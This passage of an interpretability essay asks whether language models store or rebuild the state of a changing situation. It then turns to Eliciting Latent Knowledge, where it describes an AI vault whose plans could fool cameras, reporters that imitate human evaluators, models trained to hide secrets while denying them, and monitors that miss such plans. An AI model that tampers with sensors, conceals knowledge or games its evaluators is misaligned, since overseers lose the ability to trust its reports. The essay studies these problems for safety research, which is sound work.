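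A network could instead keep a single list that gives one box for each object, and answer every question from that list. When the list misplaces the apple, two of the seven answers are wrong: the one about the box the apple is in and the one about the box on the list. The network with independent errors averages 0.7 wrong answers per story, so the list would have the same accuracy on each box if it made this kind of mistake in 35% of stories.

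| Where the seven answers put the apple | Independent errors | One list of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the correct box | 48% | 65% |
| Only in one wrong box | 4% | 35% |
| In no box | 5% | 0% |
| In two or more boxes | 43% | 0% |

The list always describes a possible arrangement, even when it is wrong. This matters for the parity argument, because a model of a situation should represent some way the situation could be, and no arrangement puts one apple in two boxes. But it also means that contradictions never reveal the list's errors. The network with independent errors goes wrong in 52 of every hundred cases, and someone who asked all seven questions could detect 48 of those from contradictions in its answers.

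Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a similar problem, that small changes to a question can lead a model to behave very differently. They think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each session might involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or that the model's behaviour might come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its words might not always match its beliefs. Neither suggestion helps much with the boxes. If a separate run of the network answers each question, we could say that seven agents disagree about the apple, but then no agent has a model of all seven boxes. And it is not obvious what goal a network would serve by giving answers about the apple that don't match its beliefs.

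A better reply is that contradictions depend on how a network stores and reads information, whether it keeps state or rebuilds it. A list organised by box, like the one in the keeping network, can list the apple in two rows. Even a perfect list produces the same figures as the middle column if the part of the network that reads it makes independent errors at each row. David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway were all stored in his memory, and they still contradicted each other.

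Rebuilding can also be exact. Many accounting systems calculate a balance by adding up transactions, and they get the same balance every time. The 48% figure depends on errors being independent, which is doubtful for a network that works from one set of records. Suppose the network mistakenly stores "apple to Box 1" as "apple to Box 2", and answers every question by finding the last record that names each object. It will then place the apple in Box 2 in every answer. Contradictions would come mainly from errors in combining the records, since the network combines them afresh for each question.

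### What each side has to defend

A defender of parity has to show that a particular network's answers are both accurate and coherent, which doesn't require looking inside the network. An experimenter could ask about all seven boxes in separate runs on the same story, then count how often the answers describe a possible arrangement. In the example, the answers about the apple would be coherent in roughly 51% of stories if the errors were independent, and in close to 100% if they all came from shared records. A result near 51% would count heavily against the reliability premise for that network, however well it answered single questions. A high result would support the premise but wouldn't show whether the network keeps the state or rebuilds it.

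The defender also needs a version of the premise about roles that excludes the table network without simply naming rebuilding as an acceptable method. Requiring the network to work out answers to new cases from information about the boxes seems to do this.

Anyone who thinks keeping the state is better than rebuilding it has to name something that only keeping provides. Discreteness and coherence don't qualify. The best candidate is that a system with an up-to-date description can use it without being asked. Audi's loud talker would have known she was too loud if she had thought about it, but she carried on. A network that works out the state only on demand could have the same weakness, since something has to prompt it to do so.

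Suppose the box story begins by saying that the bottom of any box falls out if someone lifts it with more than two things inside. After the last move, the story continues, "Sam picked up Box 1 and ...". A network with a current table already has the contents of Box 1 available. A network that rebuilds state has to work out the contents when the story mentions lifting. If it listed three objects when asked but predicted that Sam would carry the box across the room with nothing falling out, its ability to answer questions would not be guiding its other predictions correctly, and the premise about reliability would be false of it. If it did as well on indirect cases as on direct questions, the opponent would have little left to object to except when the network computes the contents.

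People would not score perfectly on such a test either. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people failed to notice relevant moving objects unless someone drew attention to them. A fair version of the test would therefore compare networks with human readers of the same stories and vary how strongly the text hints that the contents of the box matter.

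## What probes, edits and logs can show about state computed on demand

Researchers who write that a language model "represents the contents of the boxes" may be making any of three claims. The information claim is that someone could work out the contents from the model's activations. The computation claim is that the model has already worked them out at a particular point in the text, so later steps can use the result directly. The ability claim is that the model would work them out if a question required it.

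Just before the question about Box 1, the imaginary networks differ in which of these claims are true of them. All three are true of the keeping network. The information and ability claims are true of the rebuilding network, but the computation claim is false. Only the information claim is true of a faulty network that records every change correctly but can't combine the records.

A probe that recovers the contents supports the information claim, and correct answers support the ability claim. The computation claim also requires a probe to find the state in a simple form at a definite place in the text, and an intervention to show that later steps use it.

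Probes can disagree with a model's own answers. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) asked models to report features of optimisation problems and also trained probes to recover those features from the activations. Part of the models' difficulty seemed to come from writing the answer, since the relevant information was present in the activations. In other cases the models answered well and the probes did worse, perhaps because a model could take the answer from the wording of the input.

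### What a probe can miss

A probe can fail because researchers attached it to the wrong token. Tang and colleagues trained probes on CodeLlama-13B that found 63% of the queried box's objects at the final "the". Two words earlier, at the box number in the question, the probes found just 36%, and only 9% of their placements were correct. Someone who had probed only the box number might have concluded that the model never works out what the box contains.

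*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes both reading the vector of a single token and averaging the vectors of many. Averaging lets researchers avoid choosing a token, but it can lose the current state. Suppose the keeping network writes a table after each of four sentences. In one story, the apple starts in Box 0 and moves to Box 1 in the last sentence, so the tables put it in Boxes 0, 0, 0 and 1. In another, it starts in Box 1 and moves to Box 0 in the second sentence, so the tables put it in Boxes 1, 0, 0 and 0. Both stories average to three quarters Box 0 and one quarter Box 1, although the apple ends up in different boxes. No probe could distinguish the stories using the averaged tables, even though the last table is correct in each.

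The state may also be in a format that the method can't detect. For example, the Jacobian lens missed the character count that Sonnet 4.5 used for line breaks.

Alternatively, the network may hold the state in pieces. In a world with only two boxes, for example, a network might perfectly store where an object started and whether it has since changed boxes, without combining the two. The object is in Box 1 if it started there and hasn't moved, or if it started in Box 0 and has. A linear probe for the object's location, which adds up weighted evidence and applies a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations of starting box and movement right. If the combinations are equally common, the best probe scores 75%, which could be mistaken for a sign that the network stores the location imprecisely.

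### When the probe does the work

A more powerful probe, with a hidden layer, would score 100% in the world with two boxes, but the probe itself would then be computing where the object is. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls this the attribution problem, meaning that a good score may reflect structure in the activations or the probe's own capacity to fit the answers.

A probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representations it is trained on. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring that ability by training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels.

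*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains the procedure with parts of speech. A probe might label "walk" correctly because it has learned that this word goes with "verb", without detecting anything about the word's role in a sentence. For the control task, researchers assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabel all their texts to match. If "walk" becomes an adjective, it is an adjective everywhere. Knowledge of grammar is no help with these labels, so a probe that predicts them well has presumably memorised the words. Researchers then calculate

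$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 97% on real labels and 95% on random ones has a selectivity of only 2 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers cannot tell from such a result whether the probe relied on irrelevant features. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as probes with hidden layers and were more selective.

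*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in a control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 94.28% on real parts of speech and 74.48% on random ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task must come entirely from the probe.

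Box experiments need a different control. Tang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each object, so if the control task put the apple in Box 4 in every story, the apple probe could score 100% by always answering 4. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves a similar problem. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

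A similar control would suit the box story, because its opening sentence lists the boxes in order and an object's position there reveals where it started. A probe could use this to place every unmoved object correctly. Researchers could measure the score that position alone produces by shuffling the final locations among objects that different stories introduce at the same position.

Control tasks can show that a probe has memorised its answers, but not that it has combined information the network left separate. The linear probe that adds up the rebuilding network's update records would do badly on random locations, because adding the records gives only the true arrangement. Its selectivity would therefore be high, even though the network had never computed the arrangement. High selectivity is good evidence that the information is present in the network, but it leaves open whether the network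 computed the arrangement.

### Questions that create the state

To find out what a model represents, researchers often add a question to the text and probe the activations at the end of it. In the rebuilding network, the question makes the network compute the contents of Box 1, so the probe finds a state that did not exist before the question. If researchers asked about seven boxes, each in a separate run, they might find the correct state every time. That would be good evidence for the ability claim, but it would not show that any single run contained more than one of those states.

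The belief probes that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss can have the same effect, because researchers first run the sentence being tested through the model. The sentence "The apple is in Box 1" names an object and a box, and the network may not work out whether this is true until it processes the sentence.

Researchers can help check whether a question created the state by probing a transformer at the last full stop of the story and again after the question. The activations at the full stop are the same whatever question follows, so the question can't have created a state that is already present there. If the state appears only after the question, the network may have computed it on demand, or may have copied one row from a table at a token that nobody probed. An intervention can help to decide between these.

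### Edits that should spread

Correcting an entry in a table changes every later answer that depends on it, while correcting a single answer leaves the others as they were. This suggests an edit-propagation test, in which an experimenter changes one fact inside a network and counts how many later answers change to match.

The shortened box story ends with the peach, the watch and the apple in Box 1 and nothing in Boxes 0 and 2. The experimenter edits the activations to try to put the apple in Box 2, then asks about all three boxes. Each question goes to a separate copy of the run so that one answer cannot influence another. The experimenter then adds the sentence "Put the key into Box 2" and asks all three questions again.

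Four of the six answers should change. Box 1 should lose the apple and Box 2 should gain it, both before and after the key arrives. Box 0 should stay empty.

| Edit | Keeping network | Rebuilding network |
|---|---|---|
| Put the apple in Box 2 in the latest table | 4 of 4 answers change | There is no table to edit |
| Delete the apple from the contents gathered for the first question about Box 1 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
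| Change the record of the last move to "apple from Box 0 to Box 2" | 0 of 4, if the network has already written its table | 4 of 4 |

The edit to the table lasts because the keeping network builds its next table from the edited one, so Box 2 ends up with the apple and the key. The edit to the gathered contents affects only one answer in either network, because the network goes back to its table or its records for the next question. To change the rebuilding network's answers lastingly, the experimenter has to edit the record of the move.

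A high count is therefore not enough to show that a network keeps state. The evidence also depends on which activations the experimenter edited and whether the answers changed correctly. For example, in the story with two pills, erasing CodeLlama-13B's remove tag often restored the pill in Box 3, but the same edit would probably also bring back the pill in Box 0, which would be wrong. Tang and colleagues scored their edits on questions about one box, so they did not test this.

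Their results do suggest where to make the edits in a real model. In some early layers, erasing the signal that a "Put" sentence leaves at its box number made the model omit the new object but still name the others. Erasing the signal at the object's name worked less well. The remove tag, however, matters only at the object's name, so running the edit-propagation test on this model would require editing additions and removals at different words.

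An edit that fails to spread is weaker evidence than one that spreads. The network might hold several copies of the table, and the experimenter might have changed only one. Some models, for example, keep copies of a person's traits at more than one token. The edit might also have produced activations unlike any that real text produces.

### Four standards for belief

Even if an edit spreads as it should, the state may not qualify as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation in a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

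A representation is accurate if what researchers decode from it is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. The contents of Box 1 can meet this standard once the question has been asked, but before then the last token holds nothing to decode. Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties coincide with truth in any practical set of test sentences. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to recognise true statements, using sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

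Coherence means that the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another, that rewording a sentence does not change them, and that the method works on compound sentences such as "The apple is in Box 1 and the jar is not". Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer will not think it is both even and odd.

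A network that rebuilds world state on demand may never hold two answers at once, so researchers would have to compare what it computes in separate runs. This is a difficulty because Herrmann and Levinstein's standards concern beliefs at a single time and leave open how beliefs at different times should relate. Separate runs seem a fair substitute for simultaneous answers, since every run has identical activations up to the end of the story.

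Uniformity means that one decoding method works across different subjects. Answers computed on demand might be fairly uniform, because a network could gather them in the same format at the end of any question. Update records might be less uniform, because CodeLlama-13B marks additions and removals at different words. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard, since what counts as uniform depends on the methods available. They cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes for truth work better in later layers as sentences become more logically complex, which makes sense if a model evaluates two statements before it evaluates their conjunction. A method that picked the right layer for each kind of sentence could still be uniform. So could a method that found the update records and combined them, but then the probe would be computing the state rather than the network.

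A model uses a representation if it relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine an intervention that pushes a model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then advises someone to take a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, that is evidence of use. State computed on demand meets this standard for the answer to the question that prompted it. To test whether it guides anything else, an experimenter could return to the story in which the bottom falls out of any box that holds more than two things, and delete the apple from the contents the network has gathered when Sam picks up Box 1. If the network uses those contents, it should now predict that the bottom will stay in.

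Herrmann and Levinstein look for internal representations, but they grant that many accounts of belief do not require them. Decision theorists, for example, infer beliefs from preferences. An experimenter can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose which one will win them a dollar if it happens. A language model can't receive the dollar and may have no preference for money, but researchers can inspect and edit its activations, which they can't do with a person.

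On an account like Schwitzgebel's, a network may believe the answer to a question even if none of its representations meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief before the question is asked. They think attributing beliefs to a model would be much less helpful if no representation met their standards. That seems right for someone who wants to read a belief from the activations, but too strict for someone who only wants to predict the model's answers.

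### Logging thoughts

Chalmers would like to build a log of attitudes, a more ambitious goal that he calls thought logging. His example log, for a chess program, lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

If researchers took up his option of logging only occurrent attitudes, the log for the rebuilding network would look something like this:

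- Opening description: the apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, the jar is in Box 2
- After the first operation: the watch went into Box 1
- After the second: the jar came out of Box 2
- After the third: the apple went from Box 0 to Box 1
- At the question: Box 1 contains the peach, the watch and the apple

The log never lists Box 0 or Box 2 as empty, although the network would answer correctly about both if asked. Someone who read only the entry for the third operation would learn that the apple had moved but nothing about the peach. The log would also omit facts stored in the weights that the text did not activate, such as the capital of France, and rules that the network follows without representing them.

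A log could mislead an inspector when a model computes its state on demand. Suppose a model that interviews job candidates works out its assessment only when someone asks for a recommendation. The interview log would contain no verdict. An inspector might suspect the model of hiding one, or assume that nothing the candidate said would count against them, and both conclusions could be wrong.

Two extensions that Chalmers suggests would help. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier ones that support it, and mechanism logging would record the process that produced it. The entry about Box 1 would then point back to the opening description and the records of the watch and the apple, and would show that the network combined them only when the question was asked. Chalmers also suggests searching for particular attitudes, which is riskier for a network that rebuilds state. If the search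 works by asking the network questions, the log will include states that the search itself caused.

The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises the worry that a log of a system's thoughts depends on the interpreter's choices. It starts from the view that a system's beliefs and desires are whatever makes the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. Following Quine and Davidson, it argues that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit equally well, even if the interpreter assumes the system is rational, so there might be no unique sequence of thoughts to log. It concludes that we must either give up this view of belief or justify strict constraints that select one interpretation.

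The box story contains a milder version of the problem. Just before the question, one interpreter might log "the apple moved from Box 0 to Box 1" and another "the apple is in Box 1". Both entries fit the network's answers. Edits can show that the activations hold a record of a move, which limits the interpreter's choice. But the interpreter still has to decide how much derivation to allow, which determines whether to log the conclusion as well, and how much attention a record must receive to count as occurrent. These choices do little harm if the interpreter publishes them with the log.

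### Wording the claims

Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by stating which place in the text a claim is about and what kind of evidence supports it. The table lists suggested wordings for a paper on the box story, each with an overstatement to avoid.

| Evidence | Wording that the evidence supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe at one token succeeds and clearly beats a suitable control | "At the last full stop, the activations carry the contents of every box in a form that a linear probe can read." | "The model uses a table of the boxes." |
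| A probe succeeds only when it combines many tokens | "The update records together determine the contents of every box." | "The model has worked out the contents of every box." |
| Probes fail | "Linear probes did not recover the contents at the tokens we tried." | "The model does not track the boxes." |
| The model answers correctly | "The model gives the contents of a box correctly when asked." | "The model had worked out the contents before the question." |
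| A probe succeeds after the question but not before it | "The contents of Box 1 appear at the last token once the question names the box." | "The model represents the contents of all the boxes." |
| An edit changes one answer | "The model uses this representation to answer this question." | "The model's picture of the boxes has changed." |
| An edit to a record changes every answer that should change, and no others | "The model's answers depend on this record of the move." | "The model keeps an up-to-date table." |
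| A log of occurrent states has no entry for Box 2 | "By our criteria, no state about Box 2 was active at this point." | "The model has no information about Box 2." |

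## Eliciting knowledge that a model has not yet computed

A researcher who reads a model's activations can miss a fact that the model would work out if asked. This matters most when people depend on the model for something they can't check themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known account of that situation. It describes the problem of training a model to report its latent knowledge, which is what the model knows but may not report.

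### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has a camera and so many moving parts that its owner has an AI system operate them. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera will record. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

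But people judge each sequence of actions only by its predicted video. A sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good. More cameras would help, but a capable enough search might find ways to fool those too. Still, a predictor that correctly forecasts the video after someone has tampered with the camera must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

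The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask about situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, but this doesn't ensure honesty in harder ones, because two very different reporters would be right in every easy case. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person who watched the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. When a fake has replaced the diamond, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is on the pedestal. If the people who write the training answers ever make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

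*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. If a training method does not distinguish among systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator. This can happen even if every evaluation was correct, as long as the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system imitates the evaluator. The theorem applies to methods that judge only behaviour, which gives researchers a reason to look inside the system. But a network that computes state on demand may not have computed the answer yet.

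### What the predictor knows

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but they list features that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. The question is about something definite in the world, and the model understands the words. Some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and this correlation is part of why the model predicts well, including in the case at hand. They do not offer these as necessary conditions, and they leave doubtful cases to human judgement. They think this is enough for now, because every existing proposal fails in cases where nobody doubts that the model knew. The Alignment Research Center limited the problem in the same way, to straightforward questions whose answer is unambiguous and known by the model.

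*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't directly discuss facts that the predictor could work out but has not. The question can't arise in its main test case, where the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and computes how likely every variable's values are before it predicts the video. The report comes closer when it imagines an AI system that forecasts events from principles about society that never refer to any individual's beliefs, and notes that someone could still translate those principles into predictions about individuals. It also considers asking a model what would have happened if people had acted differently, and suggests that this may go beyond eliciting latent knowledge.

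Friedl and colleagues do give a formal definition, of honesty. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a system's model of the world and $o$ what it has observed. Its answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if, for every other possible value $\hat{y}$,

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_{\mathcal{M}}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o)$$

These probabilities depend on what the system's model of the world implies, whether or not the system has calculated it. In the rebuilding network, the opening arrangement and the three update records give probability 1 to the peach, the watch and the apple being in Box 1 before anyone asks. Friedl and colleagues ignore differences in computing power by assuming that every system makes the best possible use of its model. That is reasonable for their theorem, but it means the definition can't distinguish having an answer from being able to work one out. Taken literally,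 the definition counts a person who understands arithmetic as dishonest when she gets a long sum wrong.

### Three ways to lose a diamond

Suppose the vault's machinery swaps the diamond for a glass copy and sends the real one down a chute to the street. The predicted video shows what looks like a diamond on the pedestal, and someone asks the reporter whether the diamond is still in the vault. An honest reporter's task depends on what the predictor has computed.

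A lamp in the camera's view lights up when the diamond reaches the bottom of the chute. To predict the lamp, the predictor works out that the diamond will be there. An honest reporter only has to put this knowledge into words. An experimenter could confirm that the predictor uses the diamond's location by changing the represented location and checking that the lamp no longer lights up in the predicted video.

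**The network represents each movement but never combines them.** This version has no lamp. The machinery moves whatever is on the pedestal to a drawer, then the drawer's contents to a hatch, then the hatch's contents to the chute. Each motor shakes the camera slightly, so the predictor represents each movement to predict the shaking. The picture doesn't depend on where the diamond ends up, so no part of the network puts the movements together.

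An honest reporter could list the three movements, which the predictor knows, and leave the owner to conclude that the diamond has gone. If the reporter instead answers that the diamond has gone, it draws that conclusion itself from the predictor's knowledge. In Audi's terms, the predictor had at most a disposition to believe it. A reporter that replied that the predictor has no representation of the diamond's location would describe the activations correctly but badly mislead the owner.

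The first action freezes the camera's picture. Nothing that happens in the room afterward can affect the video, so the predictor can predict the video without computing what the remaining actions do. Those actions are in its input, and its weights contain enough information about the machinery to work out their effects. To answer a question about these effects, the reporter has to make the predictor compute them for the first time, so asking the question produces the knowledge in the answer.

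By the criteria of Christiano and colleagues, this last predictor knows that the picture is frozen, because its prediction depends on that, but not that the diamond is gone, because that fact does not improve its predictions. Christiano and colleagues think evaluators could avoid plans that tamper with the sensors just by asking whether the video shows what is really happening. With the frozen camera, the predictor can answer this usefully without any new reasoning about the diamond. The question helps less with the glass copy, because the camera is accurately recording a fake.

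Real predictors may not divide so neatly. A predictor that often had to locate the diamond during training might locate it every time, even when it doesn't need to, much as the Othello network represents squares that don't affect the next move.

### How much work a reporter may do

Even the direct translator has to do some computation. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the predictor represents what is at each point in space, while people think in terms such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator has to search the points for the diamond and choose the description that fits. Another of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while the people in this world see moving objects made of many cells. To answer a question about an object, the translator has to know its pattern of cells,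 look for that pattern in every history the predictor considers possible, and add up the probabilities.

The predictor in that example computes the whole situation cell by cell without representing any object as such, and the translator redescribes the result. With the diamond's movements, however, the predictor has not computed the diamond's location in any terms. This difference doesn't depend on the amount of computation, since finding a large pattern among thousands of cells can take far more steps than following three movements.

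A limit on computation therefore can't separate translating from solving the problem, and it can also favour the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising slow reporters, because the human simulator has to infer everything a person would conclude from the video, while the translator may only have to look up an answer. They object that translation could be slower if the predictor were large enough. The same can happen in a small network if the predictor stores only records of the diamond's movements. Suppose the simulator always takes 20 steps. An honest reporter takes one step if the predictor has computed the diamond's location, but one step per movement if it has to follow the records. With three movements to follow, the honest reporter is much faster, but with thirty it is slower and the penalty favours the simulator.

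Removing the limit causes the opposite problem. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter penalized only for relying on the predictor's work, and not for its own computation, would rederive everything from the raw inputs. Its answers might be excellent, but we could learn nothing from them about what the predictor knew.

It seems better to test whether the answers depend on the predictor. Researchers could train an identical reporter on the camera's video and the commands alone, and count only what the original reporter gets right beyond that. They could also edit one of the predictor's records to show the drawer's contents going to a safe instead of the hatch. A reporter that combines the records should then answer that the diamond is still in the vault, while one that works from the raw commands should answer that it has gone. The human simulator would answer that it is on the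 pedestal both before and after the edit.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a related idea, penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. The penalty is meant to fall on the human simulator, which needs only the predicted video, and not on a translator, which relies on how one particular predictor encodes things. They object that a bad reporter could memorise what its predictor looks like and output nonsense when attached to any other. This strategy is less useful against the edited record, because the reporter has to give a particular new answer.

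A reporter can pass these tests and still do reasoning that the predictor could not have done. For example, a faulty predictor might store every movement correctly but have no circuit for following them. If the reporter combined those records itself, its answer would be true and would depend on the predictor, but the predictor would never have reached it. To find out what the predictor itself could work out, researchers have to ask it the question and let it combine the records. Some derivations are impractical for any system. Christiano and colleagues mention an encrypted message that an AI system could observe but have no practical way to decrypt. Even if the encrypted text determines the original message, nobody would call that message latent knowledge.

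### Experiments on hidden knowledge

In 2022 Burns and colleagues published a method for finding true answers in a model's activations without any labels to show which answers were true. They turned each question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

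The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. Most of the questions supplied a text to judge, such as a film review, so they mainly tested judgements made from context and did not test judgements about the state of a changing situation.

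In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes failed to generalise in basic ways. They also argued that properties other than truth could satisfy the formula. For example, "what most people believe" also gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. This is a serious problem for the vault, because the human simulator's answers about the diamond would satisfy the formula perfectly.

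In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly for "Alice". Before running the experiments, they considered three hypotheses. The first was that a model represents Alice's knowledge only when "Alice" is in the prompt, in which case the truth cannot be read from its activations while it answers as Bob. The second was that it represents her knowledge in every context, in which case a probe can recover the truth whatever the model writes. The third was that models represent correct or typical knowledge differently from other knowledge. Probes could often recover the truth while a model was answering as Bob. On a measure of how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones, the best probes recovered 89% of the gap between truthful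 and untruthful contexts. They recovered 75% on questions harder than those they had been trained on.

Some of these questions were about stored facts, such as capital cities, and others were sums, which a model has to work out from the prompt. The models often computed a correct answer that they did not give. But each prompt asked the question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have represented the answer without being asked.

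Gekhman and colleagues defined knowledge by ranking in *Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2025). Take a question $q$, a set $A$ of correct answers (usually different wordings of one answer) and a set $B$ of wrong ones. If $S$ is a method of scoring answers, the model's knowledge of $q$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K(q) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, b) \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,b)}{|A|\,|B|}$$

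A model's knowledge of the answer to a question can be scored by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one and finding the fraction of pairs in which a scoring function $S$ ranks the correct answer higher. For example, two correct wordings and five wrong answers make ten pairs, and ranking eight of them correctly gives a score of 0.8. Knowledge is external if $S$ uses the model's output probabilities, and internal if $S$ is a probe on its activations. In three open models that answered factual questions from memory, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by a relative average of 40%. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

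This experiment tests recognition of stored facts. The researchers supplied each candidate answer, and the probe read the resulting activations. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise it on a list, but then the list has helped bring it to mind. So the result is good evidence that the weights contain more knowledge than the models express in their answers, but it doesn't show that the correct answer was active before the researchers supplied it.

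Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its prompt nor its training data. Another answered personal questions as if the user were female (or, in a second version, male) and denied knowing the user's gender. The third followed a Base64-encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The first two secrets are stored in the weights, while the third model has to build its secret from context. All three used their secrets about as well as the original models did when given the information directly.

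A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret with the help of various methods. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. In all three settings, the most effective methods wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Methods that turned activations into words or other interpretable features also helped consistently, though less. In some examples, chosen by the researchers for clarity, these methods found signs of "female" while the model was denying that it knew the gender. Completing "My secret is:" shows only that a model can produce its secret. The evidence that these models use their secrets comes from separate tests of their behavior.

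Fuzzing, another way to make a model reveal something, adds random noise to its activations to disrupt its refusals. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) includes fuzzing and describes its performance as limited. Random noise contains no information about the secret, so any secret that emerges must come from the model. But the noise may change what the model computes, so the output is also weak evidence about what was active beforehand.

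Some recent methods train one language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about another's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) discusses these oracles and a related design, the natural language autoencoder, in which one part describes activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from the description. The paper tests oracles on models that keep a secret word, so it concerns stored knowledge. It warns that an oracle can develop blind spots for the information people want it to reveal.

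An oracle may also add conclusions that the network has not computed. It is a language model, so if it received the rebuilding network's update records and a question about Box 1, it could easily follow the moves itself. The autoencoder might be a better guide to what the network had computed, because its descriptions have to help reconstruct the activations, and a conclusion that the activations don't contain would be little help.

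| Experiment | Stored or built from context | Does the method present the question or answer to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Mostly judgements about a text in the prompt | Yes, both possible answers |
| Mallen and colleagues | Both | Yes |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Stored facts | Yes, including the correct answer |
| Cywiński and colleagues, secret word and gender | Stored in fine-tuning | Yes, when researchers write the start of the reply |
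| Cywiński and colleagues, coded instruction | Built from context | The same |

None of these experiments involves a situation that changes as the text goes on. Researchers could test this by training a model to track the contents of boxes correctly but lie about Box 1. They could then check whether the true contents appear in the activations before the question, only after it, or only once someone has written the start of an honest reply.

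### Reading the state or asking for it

A system like the SmartVault can be dangerous without hiding anything. Its search selects action sequences by their predicted video, so it could select the theft through the drawer and the hatch even if no part of the system has represented the diamond as stolen. A monitor that reads only active states would find no such representation and might approve the plan. Someone who asked where the diamond would be after the last action could learn the truth, if the predictor can follow the diamond's movements.

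Whether the question elicited knowledge or produced it doesn't matter for protecting the diamond, but it does matter for judging whether the system is deceptive. If a model claims not to know where the diamond is and then answers correctly when pressed, it may have been accurate both times. Its later answer is not evidence that it was using the fact when it chose its plan.

Researchers can learn more by reading the activations when the model makes its prediction and then asking the question in a separate copy of the run. If the activations show that the diamond is gone but the model answers that it is on the pedestal, that is good evidence of concealment, though probes can be wrong. If the activations show nothing and the model answers that the diamond is gone, the model may have worked this out only when asked, or the fact may have been active in a form the reading method can't detect, like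 the character count that Gurnee and colleagues' lens missed. If neither method finds anything, the model may not know, or both methods may have failed.

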